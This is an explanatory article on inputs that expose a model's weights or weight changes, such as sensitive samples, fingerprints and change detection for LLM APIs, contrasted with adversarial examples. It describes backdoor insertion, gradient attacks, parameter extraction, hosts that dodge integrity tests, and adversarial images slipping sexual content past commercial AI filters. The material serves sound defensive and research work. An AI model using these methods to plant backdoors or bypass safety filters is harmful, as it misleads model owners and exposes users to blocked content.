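# Inputs that reveal a model's parameters or weight changes, and how they differ from adversarial examples

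## Models, weights, queries and adversarial examples

A neural network computes its answer from an input and a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are fixed by training. Most research on specially built inputs holds the weights constant and looks for inputs that produce a wrong answer, known as adversarial examples. A smaller line of work builds or selects inputs whose answers depend strongly on the weights. Someone who can only query a model can use these inputs to check whether its weights have changed, to find out what further training taught it or, in some cases, to work out the weights.

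A company that uploads a model to a cloud service, or rents one through an API (an interface that takes requests from a program and returns answers), normally cannot inspect the file that the server runs. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) point out in *VerIDeep* that asking the server for a hash, a short checksum of the file, is little help because a dishonest provider can return an unreliable one. The customer therefore has to rely on the model's answers to queries.

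### A model as a function of weights and input

A model is a function f(θ, x), where x is the input and θ is the set of all its weights. Training adjusts θ. After training, θ stays fixed and users vary x.

A classifier small enough to work by hand has two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, two classes, cat and dog, and four weights:

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ (cat)

z₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂ (dog)

The raw scores z₁ and z₂ are the logits, and the class with the higher logit wins. For the input (0.6, 0.5) the logits are 0.7 and 0.4, so the label is cat. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

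pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here it gives 57% for cat and 43% for dog. A deep network has more layers before this last step. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases (which are also parameters) and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. In the toy classifier it is the line x₁ = x₂, and (0.6, 0.5) lies close to it. Moving the input across the boundary, for example to (0.54, 0.56), flips the label from cat to dog. Changing the weights can also flip the label, because it moves the boundary. If the first weight drops from 2 to 1.4, the cat logit at (0.6, 0.5) falls to 0.34 and the same input is classified as dog.

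The input (0.9, 0.1), by contrast, is far from the boundary, and its label is cat under both sets of weights. A user who sees only labels learns nothing from it about the change, while one who sees probabilities learns that the probability of cat drops from 92% to 87%. How much an input can show about the weights therefore depends on where it lies and what the model returns.

A language model is the same kind of object with a much longer list of classes. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary; the system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the leading logits are 5 for "Canberra", 4 for "Sydney" and 2 for "a", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Sampling temperature, T, controls how random the pick is, by dividing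 every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 the three probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. At T = 2 they are 55%, 33% and 12%, and at T = 0.1 the probability of "Canberra" exceeds 99.99%. In the limit as T approaches zero, a prompt with a single top token always yields that token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) shows that when two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, the output is a uniform random draw among them.

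### Gradients with respect to the input and to the weights

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which some output would rise if that number increased slightly while the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all the slopes efficiently.

For any model f(θ, x), one can compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input x or the parameters θ. In the toy classifier, the margin z₁ − z₂ equals 3x₁ − 3x₂. Its gradient with respect to the input is (3, −3), so raising x₁ favors cat and raising x₂ favors dog. Its gradient with respect to the four weights, in the order in which they appear above, is (x₁, x₂, −x₁, −x₂), or (0.6, 0.5, −0.6, −0.5) at the example input. In a linear model, the input gradient depends only on the weights, and the weight gradient depends only on the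 input. The weight gradient matters more here because its dependence on the input makes the output more sensitive to the weights at some inputs than at others, which is the property that sensitive samples exploit.

Computing either gradient exactly requires access to the weights. A user without that access can still estimate the input gradient if the model returns numeric scores, by making many small changes to x and measuring how the scores change. The user can't directly estimate a remote model's weight gradient this way, because that would require changing θ.

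### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), but the phenomenon is older in simpler models. NIST, the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). It also credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a gradient method in 2013.

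Szegedy and colleagues started from an image x and a target label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier return l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The weights are constant in this problem, so f takes only the image and returns a label. The last condition keeps all m pixel values in the valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised the weighted sum c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to l. They searched over c until the model labelled x + r as l.

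"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a close, hard-to-see adversarial version of every sample tried. One network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered far more than its size. Some of the perturbed images also fooled other networks. Those built for this network caused a 6.6% error rate in a larger one, and those built for the larger one caused a 20.3% error rate in this one. This effect, called transfer, lets an attacker build an input on one model and use it on another.

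Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Let J(θ, x, y) be the training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

and the adversarial example is x + η. The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel raises the loss; the sign function discards the size of each slope and keeps its direction; so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves up or down by exactly ε. This is the fast gradient sign method.

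In the toy classifier, with cat as the correct label, the loss rises when x₁ falls and when x₂ rises, so the signs of its gradient are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.06, the input (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.54, 0.56), the same point across the boundary as before. Each of the two changes lowers the margin by 0.06 × 3 = 0.18, so the margin falls by 0.36 in total, from 0.3 to −0.06.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why such small changes work. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts its output by εmn. The total shift therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With weights of the same average size as in the toy margin, a shift of 0.36 would need an ε of about 0.00004, roughly a hundredth of the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record.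 Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for this easily computed step to succeed. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the same kind of network on both ordinary and adversarial examples lowered that error rate to 17.9%.

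Projected gradient descent, which later attacks commonly use, takes many small steps of this kind and moves the input back into the permitted region after each one. Several methods for building weight-revealing inputs use the same loop and change only the quantity it maximizes.

A decade of defences has made models less vulnerable to adversarial examples, but not immune. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) test an undefended network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It labels 94.78% of ordinary images correctly, but 0% under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 186 defended models. The most robust on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. For the 30 defended models on ImageNet, a harder set,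 average accuracy is 46.69% when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Salvatore and colleagues note that accuracy figures under attack are upper bounds, since someone may yet find a stronger attack.

Adversarial examples also work against deployed systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain projected gradient descent on public copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and sent the resulting images to commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or to get sexual content past filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task.

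### What the user can see

Services differ in how much of the computation they return. The table follows the Australian example, still with three tokens and T = 1.

| What the user sees | In the example | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | θ itself | Nothing: the user can compute every output and gradient |
| All logits | 5, 4, 2 | The weights and the inner layers |
| Log-probabilities | −0.35, −1.35, −3.35 | Also the common level of the logits |
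| Top-k labels (k = 2) | "Canberra", "Sydney" | Also the distances between them |
| One label | "Canberra" | Also the runner-up |
| Sampled text | "Canberra" in about 71% of answers, "Sydney" in 26% | The probabilities, unless the user repeats the query |

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the softmax outputs. At T = 1, the difference between any two of them equals the difference between the corresponding logits. The logits themselves can't be recovered from log-probabilities alone, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the log-probabilities unchanged. Many interfaces return log-probabilities only for a few top tokens.

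Sampled text is hard to place on the scale because one answer reveals little, but repeating the query slowly recovers the probabilities. Estimating the 70.5% probability of "Canberra" from 100 queries gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and cutting that error to a tenth takes 10,000 queries. At a temperature near zero, repeating the query adds no information unless the top tokens are tied.

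White-box access means seeing the weights, grey-box access means seeing probabilities or log-probabilities but no weights, and black-box access means seeing only final answers. When a classifier returns only its top class, this is usually called the hard-label setting. Usage varies between authors. NIST sorts attackers by what they know about the system and counts one who sees confidence scores as black-box, with "score-based" and "decision-based" as subtypes. The finer distinction is useful for inputs that reveal weights, because the returned output is the only evidence. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, by He, Zhang and Lee, compares class probabilities, top-k labels and a single label, and notes that inputs that expose a change are harder to generate when the output contains less information.

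Building an input can require more access to a model than using it does. Zhang and colleagues had the weights of the CLIP models on which they built their images, but only query access to the commercial systems they attacked. The cloud customer in He and colleagues holds the original model, builds test inputs from its weights and records the correct outputs before uploading it. Afterwards she only needs to send the inputs and compare the outputs with her record. Someone who rents a model from its developer never had the weights, and must find useful inputs through the same interface that she will later use for checking. She may therefore be unable to use a method that runs as a black-box test, if building its inputs requires the weights.

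### How weights change after release

A served model can come to differ from its reference copy in several ways, some of them routine and some hostile.

- Fine-tuning continues training on new data, usually to teach a task or a style, and may move every weight.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning: it freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA.
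- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds nearly all of them slightly.
- Pruning sets weights that seem unimportant to zero, or removes them.
- Backdoor insertion alters the weights so that a chosen trigger produces an answer of the attacker's choice, while ordinary inputs give ordinary answers.
- Replacement puts another model behind the same interface, often a smaller one that costs less to run.

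Ordinary accuracy tests can miss most of these changes. He and colleagues describe a face recogniser with a backdoor that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same man, but otherwise gives correct names. They also cite a compression of the image classifier VGG-16 that cut its storage 49-fold and lowered its accuracy by only 0.33%. A customer who checked a few hundred ordinary images would expect about one extra mistake.

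## How the aim differs from that of an adversarial example

An adversarial example involves two inputs, x and a slightly altered x + Δx, and one set of weights:

f(θ, x + Δx) ≠ f(θ, x)

An input that exposes a weight change involves one input and two sets of weights:

f(θ, x) ≠ f(θ + Δθ, x)

Someone searching for an adversarial example controls Δx, the change to the input. When the search is for an input x that reveals a change to the model's weights, somebody else chooses that change, Δθ, often after the search is over, so x has to work for changes the searcher cannot list in advance. In parameter extraction, the weights θ are unknown at the start, and the attacker solves for them using pairs of inputs and the model's answers.

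An adversarial example requires a correct answer for the model to get wrong, normally the one a person would give. To detect a weight change, a user needs only a record of the model's earlier outputs. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) tests image classifiers with pictures whose pixels are each randomly set to 0 or 1. Such a picture has no correct class, but the label the model gives it can still change when the weights change.

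### The comparison by He, Zhang and Lee

He et al. introduced sensitive samples, which are inputs optimised so that small changes to the weights produce large changes in the output, and contrasted them with adversarial examples in a table. In their notation, z′ is an ordinary image z plus a small perturbation.

| | Sensitive samples | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Transformed inputs | Transformed inputs |
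| Purpose | Defence | Attack |
| Setting | The parameters change: f(θ, z′) ≠ f(θ + Δθ, z′) | The input changes: f(θ, x + Δx) ≠ f(θ, x) |
| Generation | White-box | White-box or black-box |
| Use | Black-box | Black-box |
| Optimisation goal | Maximise the sensitivity of the output to the parameters | Maximise the cost function (other approaches exist) |

The table describes their own method accurately. For weight-revealing inputs in general, the row that still separates the two kinds is the setting.

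The distinction in the purpose row has exceptions on both sides. Inputs that reveal weights can serve an attacker who wants to steal the model's parameters from its owner. Le Merrer and Trédan explain that their method uses only labels because earlier attackers had used returned probabilities to help steal models, so a cautious operator withholds them. Adversarial examples can also serve a defender. One of the algorithms in *TamperNN* runs the fast gradient sign method with a step just large enough to produce the required number of misclassified images. Le Merrer and Trédan expected these images to lie so close to the decision boundary that even a slight shift in the boundary would change their labels. On three classifiers of digit images they used steps of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.14, where Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.25. An image built this way is an adversarial example under the original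 weights, and if its label changes after tampering, it also satisfies the second inequality.

The gradient method needs white-box access to generate its inputs, but later methods do not. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) alters images inside a generative model and keeps those near the point where the classifier's label changes, which requires only the classifier's answers. For language models, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses queries alone to find border inputs, which are prompts for which the most likely next tokens are tied. A user of these methods has a weaker reference, because she has no copy of the model that she knows to be right. She compares today's model with the one that answered her first queries, and if the provider had already altered it by then, the altered model becomes her standard.

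Both kinds of input can be used with black-box access, and weight-revealing inputs are meant for it almost by definition. A checker who can read the remote model's weights can compare them directly and doesn't need special inputs, so Le Merrer and Trédan set that case aside. Adversarial examples are still useful with white-box access, because developers build them against their own models to measure robustness.

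Both kinds of input in the table are ordinary inputs with small changes, but the changes are kept small for different reasons. A small change to an adversarial example keeps the correct answer fixed, since a picture that still looks like a cat should still get the label "cat". The customer limits the change to a sensitive sample so that the host will mistake the test image for normal traffic. Some weight-revealing inputs are not changed at all. For example, another algorithm in *TamperNN* makes a small random change to every weight of the original model and keeps the ordinary test images whose labels change.

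The optimisation goal varies most. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods of building test inputs for image classifiers. One, by He and colleagues, increases the gradient with respect to the weights. IBSF and SDBF push the leading classes towards a tie, and *PublicCheck* searches for the boundary between classes. MiSentry maximises the disagreement between the original model and a collection of modified copies. All five are designed to find inputs that satisfy the inequality in the setting row.

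### A worked example with two weights

The choice among these objectives depends on what the service returns, and a classifier with two weights is enough to show why. Take the score

z = 2x₁ − x₂

and let the label be "cat" when z is positive and "dog" when it is negative. At x = (1, 1) the score is 1.

To build an adversarial example, the attacker moves the input against the gradient. The gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector (2, −1), whose length is √5, about 2.236. A step of length 0.5 in the opposite direction leads to

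(1, 1) − 0.5 · (2, −1)/√5 ≈ (0.553, 1.224)

where the score is 1 − 0.5√5 ≈ −0.118. The label flips from cat to dog, and the weights have not moved.

Now keep the input where it is and change the weights by Δw = (0.1, −0.2), so that the score becomes 2.1x₁ − 1.2x₂. The score at any input shifts by

Δw · x = 0.1x₁ − 0.2x₂

The gradient with respect to the weights is therefore x, so the largest shift that a weight change of a given length can cause is proportional to the length of x.

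| Input | z before | z after | Shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Cat, then cat |
| (10, 10) | 10 | 9 | −1 | Cat, then cat |
| (1, 2) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Tie, then dog |
| (2, 4) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Tie, then dog |

If the service returns the score, larger inputs help reveal the change. For example, if the service rounds scores to whole numbers, the input (1, 1) gives 1 both before and after the change, while (10, 10) gives 10 before and 9 after.

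If the service returns only the label, (10, 10) is as useless as (1, 1), because multiplying an input by ten multiplies its score by ten under both sets of weights and can't change the sign of either score. The label flips only when the weight change shifts the score toward zero by more than the score's distance from zero, so the input must also lie near a tie. Deep networks have biases and nonlinear layers, so their scores don't generally scale proportionally with the input, but the condition for a flip is the same: the shift has to overcome the gap between the scores of the top two classes.

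An input with an exact tie can fail to reveal a weight change to a checker who sees one label per input. Software has to break the tie, and if it chooses "dog", then (1, 2) is labeled "dog" both before and after the change. A point slightly on the cat side, such as (1, 1.99), works better because its score falls from 0.01 to −0.288, which changes its label to "dog". The opposite weight change, (−0.1, 0.2), raises that point's score and leaves its label as "cat". It also raises the score of (1, 2.01) from −0.01 to 0.292, which changes that point's label from "dog" to "cat". A checker who doesn't know the direction of the change therefore needs inputs on both sides of the boundary.

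Some weight changes can't be detected with any input if only the labels are visible. For example, adding (0.2, −0.1) to the weights gives (2.2, −1.1), which is the old vector times 1.1. This multiplies every score by 1.1, so no label changes. Le Merrer and Trédan state the general limit that someone who sees only labels can distinguish two models if and only if the models give different labels to at least one input.

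Experiments with real networks are consistent with both parts of the example. When He and colleagues optimised sensitive samples for a face recogniser with a single layer of weights, the images became brighter than the originals, with many pixels at the maximum of 255. We would expect this if the weight gradient grows with the input.

For services that return only labels, Hoque and colleagues measure sensitivity as the probability that a label flips. They fix a distribution T of modified weights θ′ and define

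s_T(x) = Pr[label under θ′ ≠ label under θ], with θ′ drawn from T

In tests on nine pairings of an image classifier with a dataset, each using 30 modified copies of the model, ordinary images changed label in 7.09% of cases. Inputs from an adapted version of He and colleagues' released code changed label in 12.99% of cases, and inputs from the two methods that seek ties did so in 45.76% and 49.36%.

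The average for He and colleagues' method also combines very different results. The labels of its inputs flipped far more often than those of ordinary images when an attacker had redirected the prediction for one chosen image (18.88% against 0.86%) or planted a backdoor. For the other four kinds of change, they flipped less often than those of ordinary images, as after fine-tuning of the last layer (0.01% against 0.24%). Raising the gradient evidently does not bring an input near a tie between labels. These figures count only label changes, so they don't show how the methods would compare on a service that returns probabilities, where a large gradient should help more.

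### Who distrusts whom

In an adversarial attack, the operator is trusted and the user who sends the inputs is the suspect. An integrity check reverses these roles, so the suspect answers the inputs and can tamper with the evidence. Hoque and colleagues assume a host that sees the weights, inspects every query, chooses each reply and may keep a copy of the original model to answer any query that looks like a test. They found that such a host can often recognise the test inputs.

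He and colleagues consider cases where an outsider alters a customer's model on its way to the cloud or in storage, or where the provider compresses it to save money. In both cases, they assume that the host correctly runs whatever weights it holds, and they leave it to other tools to protect that step.

Wang and colleagues divide the honest side further. A developer makes the model, an agent markets it without seeing the weights, a provider hosts it, and clients pay to query it. The developer gives the model and some encrypted training data to a trusted server, which produces the test inputs, so that agents and clients can check the model without trusting the provider. They assume that the provider knows the hosted weights and has obtained a collection of earlier test inputs, so each set of inputs is used only once. A client sends about seven inputs, and a single label that differs from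 the recorded one means that the model is not intact.

Someone who rents a language model may depend on a provider that both owns and hosts it, and the model's answers can get worse even if that provider is honest. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In parameter extraction, as in an adversarial attack, the suspected party is the user rather than the provider.

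| Situation | Who sends the inputs | Who is the suspect | What the sender knows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | An attacker | The sender | The weights, or only the answers | A wrong answer to an input with a clear right one |
| Check by the model's owner | The owner or an auditor | The host | The original weights and their answers | A changed answer if the model has changed, and no alarm otherwise |
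| Monitoring by a renter | A paying user | The provider | Earlier answers only | The same, at a cost low enough to repeat |
| Parameter extraction | An attacker | The sender | The answers, and perhaps the architecture | The weights, or weights that compute the same function |

An owner who checks a model can send several inputs and needs only one of them to give a changed answer. If each has a probability p of doing so, independently of the rest, then Le Merrer and Trédan give the chance that at least one of s inputs exposes the change as

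1 − (1 − p)ˢ

With p at 49.36%, the higher of the two tie-seeking rates, seven inputs give a 99% chance that at least one flips. At 7.09%, the rate for ordinary images, it takes 63 inputs. These numbers are optimistic for any particular change, because the rates are averages over many changes, some of which may flip almost no inputs.

A checker must also avoid false alarms, which an adversarial attacker doesn't have to do. If a classifier always returns the same label for the same image, false alarms can't occur, because a label that differs from the recorded one means the model has changed. Language-model services can return different tokens for the same prompt even at temperature zero, so a test has to allow for some variation even when the model hasn't changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore aims to minimise the sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a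 missed change.

### Three separate questions

Weight-revealing inputs can show whether a model's weights have changed, what the model learned from the change, or what the weights are. An input that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

A flipped label answers the first question and says little more. In the two-weight classifier, a flip from cat to dog at (1, 1.99) shows only that

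0.01 + Δw₁ + 1.99Δw₂ < 0

which infinitely many weight changes satisfy. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a malicious change from a legitimate update, so the customer has to prepare new test inputs after every update of her own. Even the plain "yes" needs care when the service is a language model. A new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), different hardware or a routing error can alter the answers while the weights stay the same.

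Checking whether a model has changed is also different from identifying which model is behind an interface. Both can use a fingerprint, which is a set of inputs with recorded outputs. An integrity fingerprint should stop matching after any change to the model. An ownership fingerprint is meant to identify copies of a model, so it should still match after such changes, and high sensitivity to the weights is a defect.

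The second question depends on what the new answers are. In the face recogniser with the glasses backdoor, a sensitive sample may get a new label and so expose the tampering, but the label doesn't indicate that glasses are the trigger. A photograph of someone wearing the glasses would show what the attacker taught the model, but the customer doesn't know the trigger and, as He and colleagues point out, has no way to produce a picture that contains it.

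For the third question, inputs near a tie may be unnecessary. If the two-weight classifier returns its score, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the two weights directly, 2 and −1. If it returns only labels, the attacker has to search for the boundary. Finding the tie at (1, 2) shows that w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, and the label "cat" at (1, 1) then fixes the signs, so the weights are some positive multiple of (2, −1). More labels can't reveal which multiple because, as with the rescaled weights, every positive multiple produces the same labels.

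Anyone who recovers a model's exact weights at two dates can tell whether they have changed, but it is harder to tell from the numbers what the model learned. With two weights, a change from (2, −1) to (2.1, −1.2) clearly means that x₂ now counts more heavily against "cat". A list of differences across billions of weights can't be interpreted so directly, and finding out what they do generally means running the model on inputs again.

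## Maximising the effect of the weights on the output

A customer who holds the original model can compute, for any input, how much a change in each weight would affect the output. Sensitive samples, which He and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2018 and 2019, are inputs that maximise this effect. A form of the same objective that needs less compute is now used for language models.

### Deriving the objective

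Let W be the weights that the customer wants to watch, Δw the unknown change to them, and f₁, …, fᵣ the model's r outputs, one probability per class. The ideal test input x would maximise the total squared change in the outputs:

Σᵢ (fᵢ(W + Δw, x) − fᵢ(W, x))²

The customer can't compute this, because she doesn't know Δw. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its value and slope there, gives

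fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + gᵢ · Δw

Here gᵢ = ∂fᵢ/∂W is the gradient of output i with respect to the weights, and the neglected terms shrink with the square of Δw. For a small change, then, output i shifts by about gᵢ · Δw. He and colleagues treat the square of this shift as proportional to ‖gᵢ‖², the squared length of the gradient. That removes Δw, and the customer can compute what remains before any tampering happens. Adding up the outputs gives the sensitivity of the input:

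S(x) = Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖∂f/∂W‖²_F

The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix here has one row per output and one column per weight.

Two constraints limit the search. Every pixel must stay in its valid range, such as 0 to 255, and the image may differ from a natural image v₀ by at most ε. He and colleagues solve the problem with projected gradient ascent, the loop that also produces adversarial examples:

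1. Start from the natural image v₀.
2. Compute the weight gradient of every output, and from these S.
3. Compute how S would change with each pixel, and move the pixels in the direction that raises it.
4. Return any pixel that has left the valid range to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat until the image differs too much from v₀ or 1,000 rounds have passed.

As S rises, visible artefacts appear, so the customer has to balance sensitivity against a natural look. The third step takes the most computation because S is itself built from gradients, so finding its gradient with respect to the pixels requires second derivatives. He and colleagues reduced the computation by including only the last layer's weights in W. They reasoned that all the attacks known at the time modify that layer and that the output is most sensitive to it. Generating one sample took 3.2 seconds on average on a single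 graphics card.

With only the last layer in W, S has a simple form. Let h be the list of activations that enters the layer, and leave out the biases. If f returns the logits, then S = r‖h‖², so the search simply looks for an input with a long h. If f returns probabilities, S also depends on how sure the model is. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

S = 4p²(1 − p)² ‖h‖²

The factor in front of ‖h‖² is 0.25 when the classes tie and about 0.0004 when p is 0.99. Differentiating the probabilities therefore favours inputs near a tie, where labels flip. He and colleagues define the network's output as the probabilities, so their objective favours these inputs, but a reimplementation that used logits would not.

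### Inactive units and the choice of a set

When a hidden unit's ReLU outputs zero, the weights that lead out of it have no influence on the network's output, because the network multiplies each of them by zero. He and colleagues use the chain rule to show that the slope of the output with respect to such a weight contains the unit's activation as a factor, so the slope is zero when the activation is zero. They conclude that small changes to the weight do not show in the output. With a ReLU unit, even an enormous change to an outgoing weight has no effect on that input, because the weight is still multiplied by zero. The weights that lead into the unit also have zero slope, but a large enough change to them can switch the unit on.

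A single sensitive sample can score highly on S and still leave many units inactive, so He and colleagues use an algorithm called Maximum Active-Neuron Cover to choose a set of samples that activate different units. The customer generates a large pool of sensitive samples, 500 in the 2019 experiments, and lists the units that each one activates. She picks the sample that activates the most units, then repeatedly adds the sample that activates the most units not yet covered, until she has as many samples as she wants. This greedy procedure may miss the best set, but finding that set is an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it.

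In an example with a face recogniser, ten samples chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 units, or 80.5%. If an attacker altered only the weights leading out of the other 800, all ten answers would still match the customer's records. None of the attacks in the experiments did this, and an attacker who doesn't know the samples can't be sure which units those are. Still, a unit that almost never activates on ordinary images might be a good place to attach a backdoor.

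### Results on four kinds of tampering

He and colleagues tested the samples on three image classifiers and four kinds of tampering. They planted a trojan (a backdoor) in a 16-layer face recogniser. They used poisoned training data to make a 7-layer traffic-sign classifier misread stop signs, in one version as any other sign and in another as a 100 km/h speed limit. They also compressed a 7-layer classifier of small photographs to a quarter of its size by storing the weights at lower precision, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

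The test counts a change as missed if every sample keeps its original top label. The table gives the percentage of changes missed for sets of different sizes.

| Tampering | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign read as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
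| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.83% | 0.04% |

Ordinary images can also expose these changes, but the customer needs many more of them. To reduce the missing rate for the speed-limit attack to one in 100 million, she would need 309 ordinary images or three sensitive samples. For compression, the figures are 502 and 31. Part of the gain comes from choosing the set of samples well. In the 2018 version of the stop-sign experiment, He and colleagues detected the change in 100% of trials with two samples chosen by the cover algorithm, 92.9% with two sensitive samples drawn at random, and 10.6% with two ordinary images.

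These percentages come from thousands of repeated trials, but He and colleagues describe only one network and one attack outcome for each row. The near-zero entries therefore show that the choice of samples hardly matters against those particular changes, but they are weaker evidence about other attacks, even of the same kind. Hoque and colleagues tested an adapted version of the released code on many more modified models, and it did far worse. The two experiments use different networks, attacks and ways of choosing samples, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. If the adapted code differentiates logits, the missing preference for ties could partly explain the worse results.

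To simulate an attacker with no particular plan, He and colleagues also added random noise to a fraction of the weights of a single-layer face recogniser. When they altered 1% of the weights, sensitive samples detected more than 95% of the changes. Images that they had rotated, distorted or covered with random noise did better than untouched photographs but worse than sensitive samples.

Detection is usually easier when a service returns more than one label. The next table gives the percentage of misses with a single sample. The trojan figures come from the 2019 paper and the compression figures from the 2018 version.

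| What the service returns | Trojan | Compression |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | 5.93% | 49.71% |
| Top three labels | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Top probability to two decimals | 0.43% | 50.21% |
| All probabilities to one decimal | 0.21% | 45.93% |
| All probabilities to two decimals | 0.00% | 28.79% |

Probabilities do little to help detect compression because they are rounded. The compressed model gives most of its top labels a probability that rounds to 100%, so the rounded values look the same before and after compression. The top probability does slightly worse than the top label alone, which suggests that this comparison left the label out, since adding a probability to a label can't reduce the information it carries. The top three labels do better than any of the rounded probabilities, probably because the second and third classes often have small, similar probabilities that a slight change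 in the weights can reorder.

An attacker with the intact model can generate their own sensitive samples and train the tampered model to give the original answers on them, hoping that the customer's samples will stop working too. When He and colleagues tried this, the customer's samples became better at detecting the tampering. The rate at which one of these samples missed it fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the general stop-sign attack, and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the speed-limit attack. They attribute this to the extra training, which moves the weights even further from the original in ways that other sensitive samples detect. The experiment assumes that the attacker and the customer have different samples. An attacker who has the customer's samples can train the model on the answers the customer will check, or store those answers.

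### The direction of the weight change

The derivation replaced the squared shift (gᵢ · Δw)² with the squared length ‖gᵢ‖². The exact relation is

(gᵢ · Δw)² = ‖gᵢ‖² ‖Δw‖² cos² φ

where φ is the angle between the gradient and the weight change. This angle depends on the input as well as on the change, so a longer gradient doesn't guarantee a larger shift.

An input with a higher squared gradient length S can fail to reveal a weight change that an input with a lower S reveals. For example, the two-weight classifier z = 2x₁ − x₂ has a weight gradient equal to its input. If the weights change by Δw = (0.1, −0.2), the score for the input (2, 1) shifts by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, even though S is 5. The score for (1, 1), where S is only 2, shifts by −0.1.

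The replacement is correct on average if the weight change is random and has no preferred direction, a property called isotropy. Suppose that Δw has mean zero, that its d components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that its expected squared length is ρ². Then

E[(gᵢ · Δw)²] = (ρ²/d) ‖gᵢ‖²

and the input with the highest S also has the highest expected squared shift. If some directions are likelier than others, the expectation becomes gᵢᵀ Σ gᵢ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the change. An input can then have a long gradient that lies almost entirely in directions in which the weights never move.

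Real weight changes do have preferred directions. Fine-tuning moves the weights along the gradient of a training loss, and LoRA confines the change in each matrix to a low rank. Trojans are a particularly difficult case because the attacker trains the model to keep its ordinary answers. In the derivation, this means looking for a Δw that makes gᵢ · Δw small on ordinary images. A sensitive sample is a slightly altered ordinary image, so gᵢ · Δw may be small there too. The low missing rates above show experimentally that sensitive samples can still work, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

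Storing weights at lower precision is probably the closest of the four changes to a random one, since there is little reason for rounding errors to be correlated across weights. It was also the hardest to detect, likely because rounding changes each weight so little that even a sensitive input's label flips only if the top two labels were already nearly tied.

### Constraint solvers, rounding errors and Bayesian optimisation

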